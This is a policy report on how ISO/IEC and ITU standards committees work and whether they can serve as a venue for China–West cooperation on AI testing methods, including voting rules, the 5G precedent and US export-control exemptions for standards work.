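# International standards committees as a venue for China–West cooperation on AI evaluation

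## How the committees work and who sits in them

In international standards committees, national delegations and technical experts meet to agree on written rules for products, processes and measurements. Two such venues now cover the testing of artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese, American and European experts can sit together in both. One is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. The other is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI, but China does not belong to the network through which they cooperate.

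Researchers disagree about how far the committees can make up for that absence. Some expect them to build a shared testing practice. Others see them mainly as a contest for influence, or think that dozens of countries agree too slowly, and in terms too general, to guide tests of the most capable systems. Much of this depends on procedure, so this section starts with who may propose a text, who votes on it, and how many objectors it takes to stop one.

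### Why testers need a common method

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it may cause. Many use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Others use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave.

An evaluation score means little without the method behind it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on one attempt in five. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report about 20 percent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89 percent. The wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the strictness of the grader also affect the score. Red-teaming results are even harder to compare, because whether testers find a way to break a model depends on how skilled they are and how long they try. Two testers therefore have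 to agree on a method, or at least describe their methods in the same terms, before either can check the other's result.

The government institutes have begun to do this among themselves. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institutes' first joint guidance, which covers the settings under which a model produces its outputs and the criteria for scoring them. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the testing network, from here on), does not include China. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

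### SC 42 and its members

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, created SC 42 at a plenary in Vladivostok in October 2017. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) treated that meeting, together with a Chinese white paper on AI standards published three months earlier, as China's first bid to lead in AI policy. SC 42 is the focal point for AI standards within JTC 1 and advises other ISO and IEC committees that write standards for products containing AI, in fields from medical devices to railways.

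The members of the joint ISO/IEC committee are national bodies, meaning the one organisation that represents each country. Each has one vote, however many experts it sends. A country with separate ISO and IEC members still gets a single delegation.

National bodies choose whether to join a committee as participating members or observers. Participating members must vote on proposals and drafts and contribute to meetings. Observers receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A participating member gets a reminder if it misses a required ballot, or if it skips two meetings in a row and has no experts taking part in the work. If it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer.

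The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers, 6 published standards and 22 under development. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers, 40 published documents, 61 active projects and more than 800 registered experts as of September 2025. The published total has probably risen since, because ISO's page for the committee now lists 58 standards that serve the UN's development goals. Plenaries draw about 250 people, roughly half of them online. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that delegates from more than 35 countries, including the United States and China, attended the April 2026 plenary in Singapore.

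The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the secretariat. It circulates drafts, compiles comments and runs ballots, and it must do so without favouring the United States. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American and serves until the end of 2027. A chair has no vote but has considerable influence over when a draft is ready to advance. ANSI will nominate his successor, and two-thirds of the voting participating members of JTC 1 must approve the nominee.

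Working groups draft the documents. SC 42 has five of its own and shares six active ones with other committees. National bodies appoint the experts in these groups, but the experts act in a personal capacity. A convenor chairs each group for terms of up to three years, renewable without limit. In September 2025 the convenors came from Ireland, the United States, Japan, China, Britain and half a dozen other countries. Each document also has a project leader, and often an editor who keeps the draft. Testing is the job of Joint Working Group 2, which SC 42 shares with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software and systems engineering. Both of the group's convenors are British.

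The European Commission, the OECD, the ITU and MLCommons (an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks) take part without a vote. They hold the closest form of liaison, which lets them nominate experts, comment on drafts and propose new work. The European Union has its own seat in the testing network but no vote in SC 42, where its member states' national bodies vote separately.

### From proposal to published text

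Until this autumn, JTC 1 worked under the general ISO/IEC Directives plus its own supplement. ISO (2026) told its members in May that a single edition of the Directives would come into force on 5 October 2026, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) confirmed that this edition replaces the supplement. The thresholds below come from the new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) and apply to full international standards.

| Stage | What circulates | Time for replies | What it takes to move on |
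|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at least five that vote yes and commit experts |
| Preparation | Working draft, inside the working group | None fixed | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft, for comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
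| Enquiry | Draft international standard | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same two tests as at enquiry |

All ISO and IEC national bodies may vote at the enquiry and approval stages, including those that take no other part in the committee. Abstentions and votes against a draft without technical reasons are not counted. A draft that passes enquiry and needs no technical changes is published without a final ballot. If a project has not reached the approval stage 36 months after entering the work programme, the central office cancels it, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year.

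Consensus in these committees means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed if that fails. In ISO/IEC's wording, "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal. Unanimity is nonetheless normally expected at plenaries. The heading of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) states that members passed every resolution unanimously unless the text notes otherwise.

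SC 42 also publishes technical specifications and technical reports, which are easier to approve than full standards. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing. It can contain requirements, like a standard, but it skips the enquiry stage and needs only one eight-week ballot, with two-thirds of the participating members voting in favour. Committees may publish competing specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing standard. A proposed standard that fails its vote can also be published as a specification. A technical report provides information but may not contain requirements or recommendations, and it needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting.

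The number of votes needed to block a document depends on its type. If all 49 participating members as of September 2025 voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block an international standard, because 13 is just over a quarter of the total. Blocking a technical specification would take 17 votes, and blocking a technical report would take 25. China and the United States have one vote each, so even together they could not block a document without a sizeable coalition. Delaying one is easier. If any two participating members object to the secretariat's plan for moving a committee draft forward, the draft has to go to a meeting.

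The history of one testing document gives an idea of the committees' pace. In spring 2021, SC 42 considered working with SC 7 on a proposal for "Testing for AI Systems" from SC 42's own trustworthiness group (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A formal proposal for a technical specification followed in January 2022 (AI Standards Hub, *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831*), and its scope text reappears under a new number in the draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. That draft, dated 26 May 2025 for the ballot, names Joint Working Group 2 on its cover (ISO/IEC, 2025). It moved into the publication stage on 5 August (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2*, 2025) and was published in the first days of November (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025*, 2025).

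The project took three years and ten months from formal proposal to publication, for a 34-page draft on the shorter of the two routes to a document with requirements. It ran under the old rules. Under the new ones, it would have come close to automatic cancellation, because a technical specification cannot get the extra year.

The document explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI systems, starting from the risks a system poses and choosing tests to match. ISO sells it for 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) points out that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall because sales help fund the organisations.

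Part 3 of the same series, on verification and validation, has taken longer. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal in April 2022, and ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's national body, shows a second draft up for a vote in February 2026. The rules require a second ballot when the first leads to technical changes.

### How the ITU differs

The ITU is an intergovernmental body whose members are states, but companies can join its standardisation sector, ITU-T, as sector members. They submit proposals and debate drafts alongside governments, though only states can vote when a decision goes to a formal vote.

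Study groups do the ongoing work, each in its own field, and produce Recommendations, the ITU's name for its voluntary standards. Focus groups are temporary and less formal. They are open to non-members and explore subjects that are not yet ready for a standard. A focus group cannot approve a Recommendation, so it sends its reports to a parent study group, which may or may not turn them into one.

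Most technical Recommendations go through a fast approval process. The study group agrees that a draft is mature, members get four weeks for final comments, and if nobody raises a point of substance, the text is approved. Drafts with regulatory or policy implications take longer. The ITU first consults the member states, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. At the meeting, a single member state's objection blocks approval. One government therefore has more power over a sensitive text in the ITU than over any text in SC 42, where it has one vote among several dozen.

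Fort describes the ITU as more politicised because of its place in the UN system, and relays a complaint that weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, which led several important participants, including some major American companies, to drop out. Fort concludes that ISO and IEC are the more promising venue for AI standards. Whether or not the complaint is fair, the departures mean that a Chinese expert looking for American industry counterparts is more likely to find them in SC 42.

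### Who represents China and the Western states

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) represents China in ISO and IEC, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) represents it in the ITU, according to an account of China's standards system by Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations. Much of the Chinese expertise in ISO and IEC, as well as in the ITU, comes from institutes under MIIT. These include the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which does much of the technical work on AI standards, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute active in the ITU.

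A country usually decides its vote through a mirror committee, a national group that follows the international committee's work. According to BIS, India's national body, individual experts help write the working draft, and from the committee draft onwards each country forms its opinion through its mirror committee. China's mirror committee for SC 42 is called SAC/TC28/SC42. SESEC (2026), a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reports that more than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended the committee's three-day meeting in December 2025, where a vice president of CESI presented the committee's work. Its priorities earlier that year included a benchmark for evaluating large models.

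In Western countries the national body is more often a private organisation, such as ANSI, Britain's BSI, Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, though Japan's JISC and South Korea's KATS are state bodies. In the ITU, governments represent themselves, and the State Department represents the United States. CESI's nearest American equivalent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that writes guidance on AI testing and contributes to standards work.

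Clingendael describes standard-setting as state-led in China and industry-led in the United States and Europe, but adds a qualification that matters for SC 42. Experts from private companies reportedly now do much of the drafting in China's own technical committees, while state institutions keep the formal lead. European countries run separate mirror committees, each with its own stakeholders, so they take longer to settle on a position and often vote differently from one another.

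## The case that standards committees can build shared testing practice

The case for the committees starts with the fact that they already exist. China and the Western states belong to SC 42, vote on testing documents there and know its procedure for settling disagreements. A new forum for joint work on AI testing would need political decisions in Washington and Beijing before anyone could discuss benchmarks.

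The argument includes four further claims: that experts can agree on a method without revealing secrets, that committee work carries little political risk, that trade law gives governments a reason to use the resulting standards, and that years of drafting together build habits that outlast any one document. Events support parts of this argument, but the rest is still conjecture.

### The argument, step by step

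American and Chinese delegates both attended SC 42's plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from one of the two host agencies, also listed Britain, Japan, Germany, France and South Korea among the countries expected. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) describes a public event on AI testing that the hosts held on the second day. One panel included people from NIST, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), and someone from Alibaba. David Filip, a keynote speaker, convenes SC 42's Working Group 3 and works for Huawei's research centre in Ireland. The panel shows that these people meet, but not what they would accept in a draft standard.

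A test method is a written procedure, so agreeing on one does not oblige anyone to hand over a model, its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) or its results. A committee can also settle the procedure without agreeing on what score counts as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Righetti's point that a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a bioweapon. Two governments could therefore run the same test, get the same score and disagree about whether to worry.

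SC 42 has shown that a standards committee can agree on general testing guidance. It published its specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, through a procedure that requires no member to submit a model or a score. Committees have not yet shown that they can do the same for the tests that worry governments most. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen contains expert knowledge of those subjects, and a more specific method puts more of that knowledge in the text. Experts can probably write down only the procedures around such a test safely, including how to choose the testers, how long they get and what they must record.

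Committee work is also supposed to carry little political risk. A minister who proposes joint testing with a rival has to defend the idea at home, but an engineer has little to justify when attending a scheduled working group. Experts act in a personal capacity, everyone knows the voting thresholds in advance, and no government has to sign anything. Fort proposes that staff of the AI safety institutes join on these terms, setting national interests aside to build scientific consensus.

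Some evidence suggests that technical bodies survive bad relations between their members. In a 2024 rule in the Federal Register, the US Commerce Department pointed out that the American and Russian aviation authorities both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air safety standards, despite American export restrictions on Russia. But Fort names American distrust of China's role in international standards as the main barrier to a bilateral standards track, and moving to a larger committee does not remove that distrust.

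Trade law is meant to give governments an incentive to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds China, the United States and the European Union. A member that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate aim. A similar duty covers the procedures for checking that products comply. A regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An international testing method is therefore legally safer for a government that plans to make developers test their systems, and it could let exporters run one set of tests instead of two.

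It is uncertain how far the duty applies to AI testing. The agreement covers goods, while most people use advanced AI as an online service. Its exceptions include national security and human safety, the same reasons a government would have for testing an advanced model. It also places no duty on a government that has no testing regulation.

Working together also brings benefits over time. SC 42 has published documents that define basic AI concepts, assess the robustness of neural networks and guide risk management, as Fort notes, so some common vocabulary exists on paper. It is much harder to establish whether the people who write these documents come to trust one another, and whether that trust helps when a hard question comes up. Junhua Zhu, in a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, recommends workshops at which Chinese committees would present their work to foreign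 counterparts. In a small precedent for exchange in the other direction, Microsoft and IBM contributed to the 2021 edition of China's white paper on AI standards.

Zhu expected ISO and IEC to lose influence as Washington and Beijing built a framework of their own. But membership, at least, has grown. Fort counted 39 participating members in SC 42 in August 2024, and there were 49 a year later.

### Who holds this view and what they propose

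In the most developed plan, Fort considers which group of countries should write standards for frontier AI (the most capable systems) with help from their AI safety institutes. Fort rates three groups on responsiveness (how fast they can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how many of the affected parties take part and accept the result) and technical expertise.

| Grouping in Fort | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Example |
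|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies: the ten states and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Testing, measurement and management processes | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global: the members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces between systems | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

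The global model is the easiest to start because the committee is already running. The institutes could not have their own seats, but they could advise their national bodies and have staff nominated to the working groups. Fort thinks this would also help with the low rating for expertise. National bodies are generalists that rely on domestic companies for knowledge of AI, which could let industry capture the process.

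The US–China model would need strong political backing. When Fort wrote, China had no formal AI safety institute, so the American one would have had to work with a near equivalent, such as CAICT or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Fort's proposal complicates the case that committees can build shared testing practice, because the allies, who share values and an appetite for risk, would write the test methods themselves. They could then submit the methods to SC 42, where Chinese experts could amend the finished text or vote against it but would not have helped write it. That would still be cooperation, but less than drafting the methods together from the start.

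Singapore, which belongs to both the testing network and SC 42, has since independently turned its domestic testing tools into a proposal to the committee, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. SmartCitiesWorld reported that the proposal is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. Because it went to SC 42 and not just to the network, China gets a say in it.

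China's government also supports working through international standards bodies. Premier Li Qiang announced its Action Plan for Global AI Governance in July 2025. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan supports dialogue among national standards bodies, work through the ITU, ISO and IEC, and faster progress on technical standards for security, industrial uses and ethics. This support removes one possible obstacle to shared testing, but the plan doesn't commit anyone to a test method. On the same day, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. ANSI reads the plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape AI governance, so people who see the committees as a contest between countries can also cite it.

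The leaders of the standards organisations make the broadest version of the claim. ISO, the IEC and the ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025 and opened it with a common text, the Seoul Statement. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standardisation bureau, called collaboration and consensus "exactly what drives our standards work", as quoted in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The three organisations made four commitments:

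- to bring social as well as technical questions into standards work
- to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards
- to improve cooperation between governments and companies on training and other capacity building

None of these concerns a test method. The statement comes closest in its preamble, where the organisations say that conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard) reinforces standards and so builds trust.

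Turnout was respectable, though below the more than 300 participants from 65 countries that ISO had announced. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 from 49. The Council of Europe lists the World Trade Organization and the World Bank among those present. The summit is good evidence that the three organisations want this role, but it does little to show that they can fill it for advanced AI.

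### The precedent of a single 5G standard

Mobile telephony provides better evidence that rivals can write a detailed technical standard together. For third-generation (3G) networks, Europe and Japan backed one technology, the United States another and China a third. For 5G, the industry wrote a single global standard in 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies from the United States, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Engineers from Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile drafted it with engineers from Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and finished the first full version in June 2018.

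In 2016 the engineers disagreed over which codes to use to correct transmission errors. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred LDPC codes. The group compromised by choosing LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the signals that control the connection, and the standard still worked.

The harder test came on 16 May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to send specified goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the list. Six days later the department issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let American companies keep developing 5G standards in bodies where Huawei took part. 3GPP completed the next version of the standard in July 2020.

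The cooperation outlasted a serious break in political relations, but the companies had unusually strong reasons to keep going. Operators wanted equipment from competing suppliers to work together, manufacturers wanted to sell the same phone everywhere, and firms with patents in the standard earned royalties from everyone who used it. The companies also needed the US government's permission, which took five years to reach a workable form.

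### What American experts may share with listed companies

Under US export law, telling a foreign colleague about unpublished technology can count as exporting it, so an engineer in a standards meeting has to know who else is present.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to replace the temporary licence. It let American firms release some low-level technology and software to Huawei and its listed affiliates within standards organisations. It did not cover other listed companies. The department said in the Federal Register that uncertainty about export controls had led American companies to stop sharing information in international standards bodies. Those bodies then began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

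A second rule in September 2022 extended the permission to every organisation listed under the main national-security provision. That still left gaps, because the bureau had added more than 400 entities under other provisions after June 2020. One organisation warned that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

In July 2024 the bureau removed qualifying releases from the export regulations, whoever receives them, instead of permitting releases to particular recipients. It reasoned that the security threat from losing American participation in standards work "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. This is perhaps the best evidence in the episode for the hopeful view, because a government that was tightening controls on Chinese companies decided that leaving the committees to them would be worse than releasing that technology.

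The exemption appears, as it stood in June 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*. It has three conditions:

- The release must serve a standards-related activity. That includes drafting, revising, adopting or applying a standard, and checking conformity with it.
- The technology or software must be lightly controlled. This covers items that the department's control list does not name, items it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, certain encryption items and, since October 2024, certain items for spacecraft.
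- The standard must be public already, or the participants must intend to publish it.

ISO charges for its standards, but they should still count as "published" under the US Export Administration Regulations, because the federal definition (*Published*, eCFR) includes subscriptions that anyone can buy. For drafts, participants need to be able to show that they intended to publish. *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a Linux Foundation guide to the regulations, suggests documenting that intent in meeting minutes.

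These terms allow a good deal of cooperation on AI testing. Most prompts, scoring rules and test programs are unlikely to appear on the control list. The exemption covers applying a standard as well as drafting it, so it seems to let an American and a Chinese laboratory compare how each ran a test under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2.

Technology for making dangerous pathogens or chemical weapons can require a licence even when it is shared in a standards meeting, so the exemption for standards work may not cover the details of some tests of advanced models. It also does not cover two laboratories that want to red-team a model together without working on a standard.

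The surrounding rules also keep changing. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, more employers of Chinese experts will face the restrictions, and American firms will need more licences for anything the exemption doesn't cover. On 16 November 2026 the bureau also added controls on advanced chips and on some remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A shared testing facility might need that kind of computing, though a shared text would not.

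### Where the comparison with 5G breaks down

A laboratory that departs from a testing standard still gets a score it can publish, and it may never learn that another laboratory's score measured something different. Departures from the 5G standard are easier to notice, because a phone that does not follow it does not connect, so its maker finds out at once and nobody buys it.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems connect with one another, from regulatory interoperability, where different authorities' rules are consistent enough to ease trade. 5G is a case of technical interoperability, and its standards enforce themselves because equipment has to follow them to connect. A common AI test is closer to regulatory interoperability. It mostly lacks the commercial pressure that held 3GPP together, so it works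 only if a regulator, a customer or a developer's own policy requires it.

Telecoms engineers also had a firmer idea of what they were measuring. They can count the errors on a radio link, and they broadly agree on what the count means. When Scholefield and colleagues reviewed AI evaluation in early 2025, researchers did not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. That uncertainty makes a common method more valuable but also harder to write.

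Even telecoms firms need more than the text of a standard to make their products work together. One organisation told the Commerce Department that technology standards often lack the necessary detail. Competitors therefore hold confidential "plugfests", where they connect their products and fix whatever fails. The Linux Foundation interprets the department's replies to mean that the export exemption covers plugfests.

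Two laboratories could test a written method for evaluating AI by running it on the same model, comparing scores and tracing differences to ambiguous wording in the standard. They would need a model that both can use, but much of the committees' appeal was that nobody had to hand one over. A Chinese and an American laboratory could avoid this problem by each testing an identical copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. They would learn whether the method gives the same answer in both places, but not whether it works on either side's unreleased systems.

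## The case that the committees are a contest for influence

Wong and Fedasiuk explain in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that the Chinese research institute CAICT built an AI Safety Benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, the White House told its testing centre to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. A model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan could therefore do well on the CAICT benchmark but badly on the American check.

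People who see the committees as a contest for influence worry that a testing standard can favour one country's companies or politics, because its writers decide which harms it covers and what counts as a failure. Western officials and analysts mostly accuse China of seeking that advantage. Chinese officials, and some scholars in Europe, reply that the West has had it for decades.

### What China's government plans and pays for

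Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a country that sets standards can secure its technological lead and give its companies an edge in foreign markets. They expect the spread of Beijing's approach to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise costs for American ones. They argue that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of the regime's security. They concede that China's engagement may be more show than substance, but think it still wins Beijing goodwill in developing countries. They want Washington to take part in these bodies rather than leave them to China.

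The evidence that China has a state plan for standards is strong. The US Congress ordered a study of it, which NIST commissioned from Exovera, a defence contractor's subsidiary. The study, *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), identifies the National Standardization Development Outline of 2021 as the most prominent recent statement of China's goals. The outline grew out of a research project on "China Standards 2035". Its drafters treat standards as a way to make China more competitive and strengthen its economy, and they list AI among five priority fields for standards research. They also want China to use its influence in ISO, the Belt and Road Initiative (its overseas infrastructure programme) and other forums to win acceptance for its preferred standards.

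China's failed attempts in the mid-2000s to promote its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD help to explain the effort. Since then, the government has created targets and rewards for international standards work. On SAC's reporting forms, Chinese experts state how many ISO and IEC posts they hold, how many international standards they have led or worked on, and how many of their expected votes they cast. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,700) to any organisation that had helped to write an international standard. Officials still announce the totals. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) attributes its headline figure to the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), SAC's parent body.

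Paying by quantity does not necessarily bring influence, though. An organisation paid to take part has a reason to file proposals even if nobody needs them. Exovera relays complaints from standards experts that Chinese representatives often submit many poor proposals that solve no real problem.

A meeting in Beijing on 8 April 2026, twelve days before SC 42's plenary opened in Singapore, shows in more detail how the government and companies work together. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that CESI, the standards institute under MIIT, brought together more than 30 senior figures and experts from companies including Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and ZTE, and from research institutes including CAICT. Officials from MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce also attended. CESI presented the national strategy. Huawei reported on SC 42, CAICT on the ITU, and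 Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols.

This supports the Western claim that China coordinates its standards work across companies and ministries. But the participants' purpose was partly defensive, because Chinese AI companies were going abroad without meeting the relevant international standards and found it hard to adapt to foreign rules. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for access to markets abroad. An American trade association could hold a similar meeting for the same reason.

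Chinese companies also do not accept every draft a committee proposes. Six days after the symposium, two working groups of SAC/TC28/SC42, China's mirror committee, reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing. The draft on a common way to program different makers' chips drew overwhelmingly negative feedback because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

### What Washington wants from standards bodies

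The US government also describes standards as something to win. The Action Plan begins by describing a race for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration criticizes work in the ITU, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere for burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

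ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the plan's remedy, which is to use America's position in standards bodies to push for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Michael Depp, a commentator in the CNAS edition, thought this had effectively been the American position for some time. He also pointed out that the United States had itself proposed plenty of vague codes of conduct.

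For joint work on testing, the mandate of NIST's testing centre matters more than the Action Plan. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the time of the plan. Its focus areas in a March briefing (NIST, 2026) included tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI".

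The centre has since changed its name again, and its web page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name probably stems from President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). According to the NIST page, the centre will test American and "adversary" systems, look for back doors in foreign models and work with other NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

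An expert from CAISI who joined an SC 42 working group would still act in a personal capacity. Chinese colleagues who had read CAISI's mandate might doubt that, just as American experts might doubt the independence of a colleague from CESI. The mandate also makes it harder to present state direction of standards work as uniquely Chinese.

Other Western governments have moved in the same direction, though they usually describe it in softer language. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, gives examples. Australia's industry department wants international standards for emerging technologies to reflect the country's values, innovations and expertise. The European Commission's 2022 strategy gives officials a larger role in guiding standards work. The Quad (Australia, India,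 Japan and the United States) called in 2023 for standards that reflect shared democratic values. The centre sees a marked shift away from leaving standards to private companies, but doubts that all of it affects the committees' work. Some critics have described one US–EU mechanism for sharing information on standards as little more than an agreement to exchange emails.

### The reply that the West already has the advantage

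Chinese officials describe their aims differently. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published three days after the American plan, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Xinhua news agency called China's 78 AI standards "global public goods" in its report on the SAMR announcement.

Grievance is also a motive for the effort. *Standardizing the Future*, an Atlantic Council study (Neaher, Bray and colleagues, 2021), found a common view in China that the country was too weak to demand a place in the late twentieth century, when others set up the bodies that regulate technology. This time, China wants a central role.

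In *Cooperation and Contestation* (2024), Daniel Fuchs, a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, describes international standards work as open and inclusive in principle but an "exclusive club" in practice. People from the global North hold most of the leadership posts in ISO and IEC. Fuchs cites an earlier scholar's argument that powerful economic interests in rich countries use international standards to preserve their advantage and set the terms on which other countries' firms enter the world economy.

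If Fuchs is right, a committee can treat every proposal fairly and still favour those who joined first, because they know the procedures and the existing standards and argue in a language that many of them have used at work for decades. Fuchs's account of a Sino-German smart manufacturing project, which began in 2015, shows how much newcomers have to learn. The Chinese participants wanted to master the "rules of the game", overcome language barriers and learn the existing standards. The German participants wanted access to the Chinese market and also hoped to "socialise" China into the international bodies.

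The two sides produced joint proposals for those bodies and had expert groups on AI, predictive maintenance and other topics. One German participant told Fuchs in 2020 that no other international collaboration had been as successful, and that the Chinese experts had shared ideas they would normally keep to themselves. Fuchs nevertheless asks whether the project was a form of "containment through cooperation". The project was probably both useful and self-interested, so a contest for influence need not stop people from writing a text together.

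Fuchs's interviews also suggest why Western participants might accept more Chinese influence. A European representative wanted to keep the international system attractive so that China would not set up a rival one around the Belt and Road Initiative. Others worried that a transatlantic alliance against China would break up the system they were trying to protect.

### Who holds the posts in ISO and IEC

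The most detailed public figures come from the United States Studies Centre, whose researchers collected more than two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data. They counted how many committees each country had joined as a participating member and how many leadership posts it held. The leadership count includes secretariats in both ISO and the IEC, but working group convenorships only in ISO.

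| Measure | China at the start | China at the end | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 | OECD countries together still held 84 percent |
| ISO committees joined as a participating member | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 | More than any major Western country |
| IEC secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | Germany had 38 and the United States 27 |

Both sides of the debate can use these numbers. China's posts in ISO increased more than seventeenfold in 25 years, and it overtook Japan, France and Britain between 2019 and 2022. Yet the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Japan and South Korea, still dominates. In 2023 its members held about 84 percent of ISO's leadership posts, compared with between 11 and 12 percent for China and 4.5 percent for all other countries.

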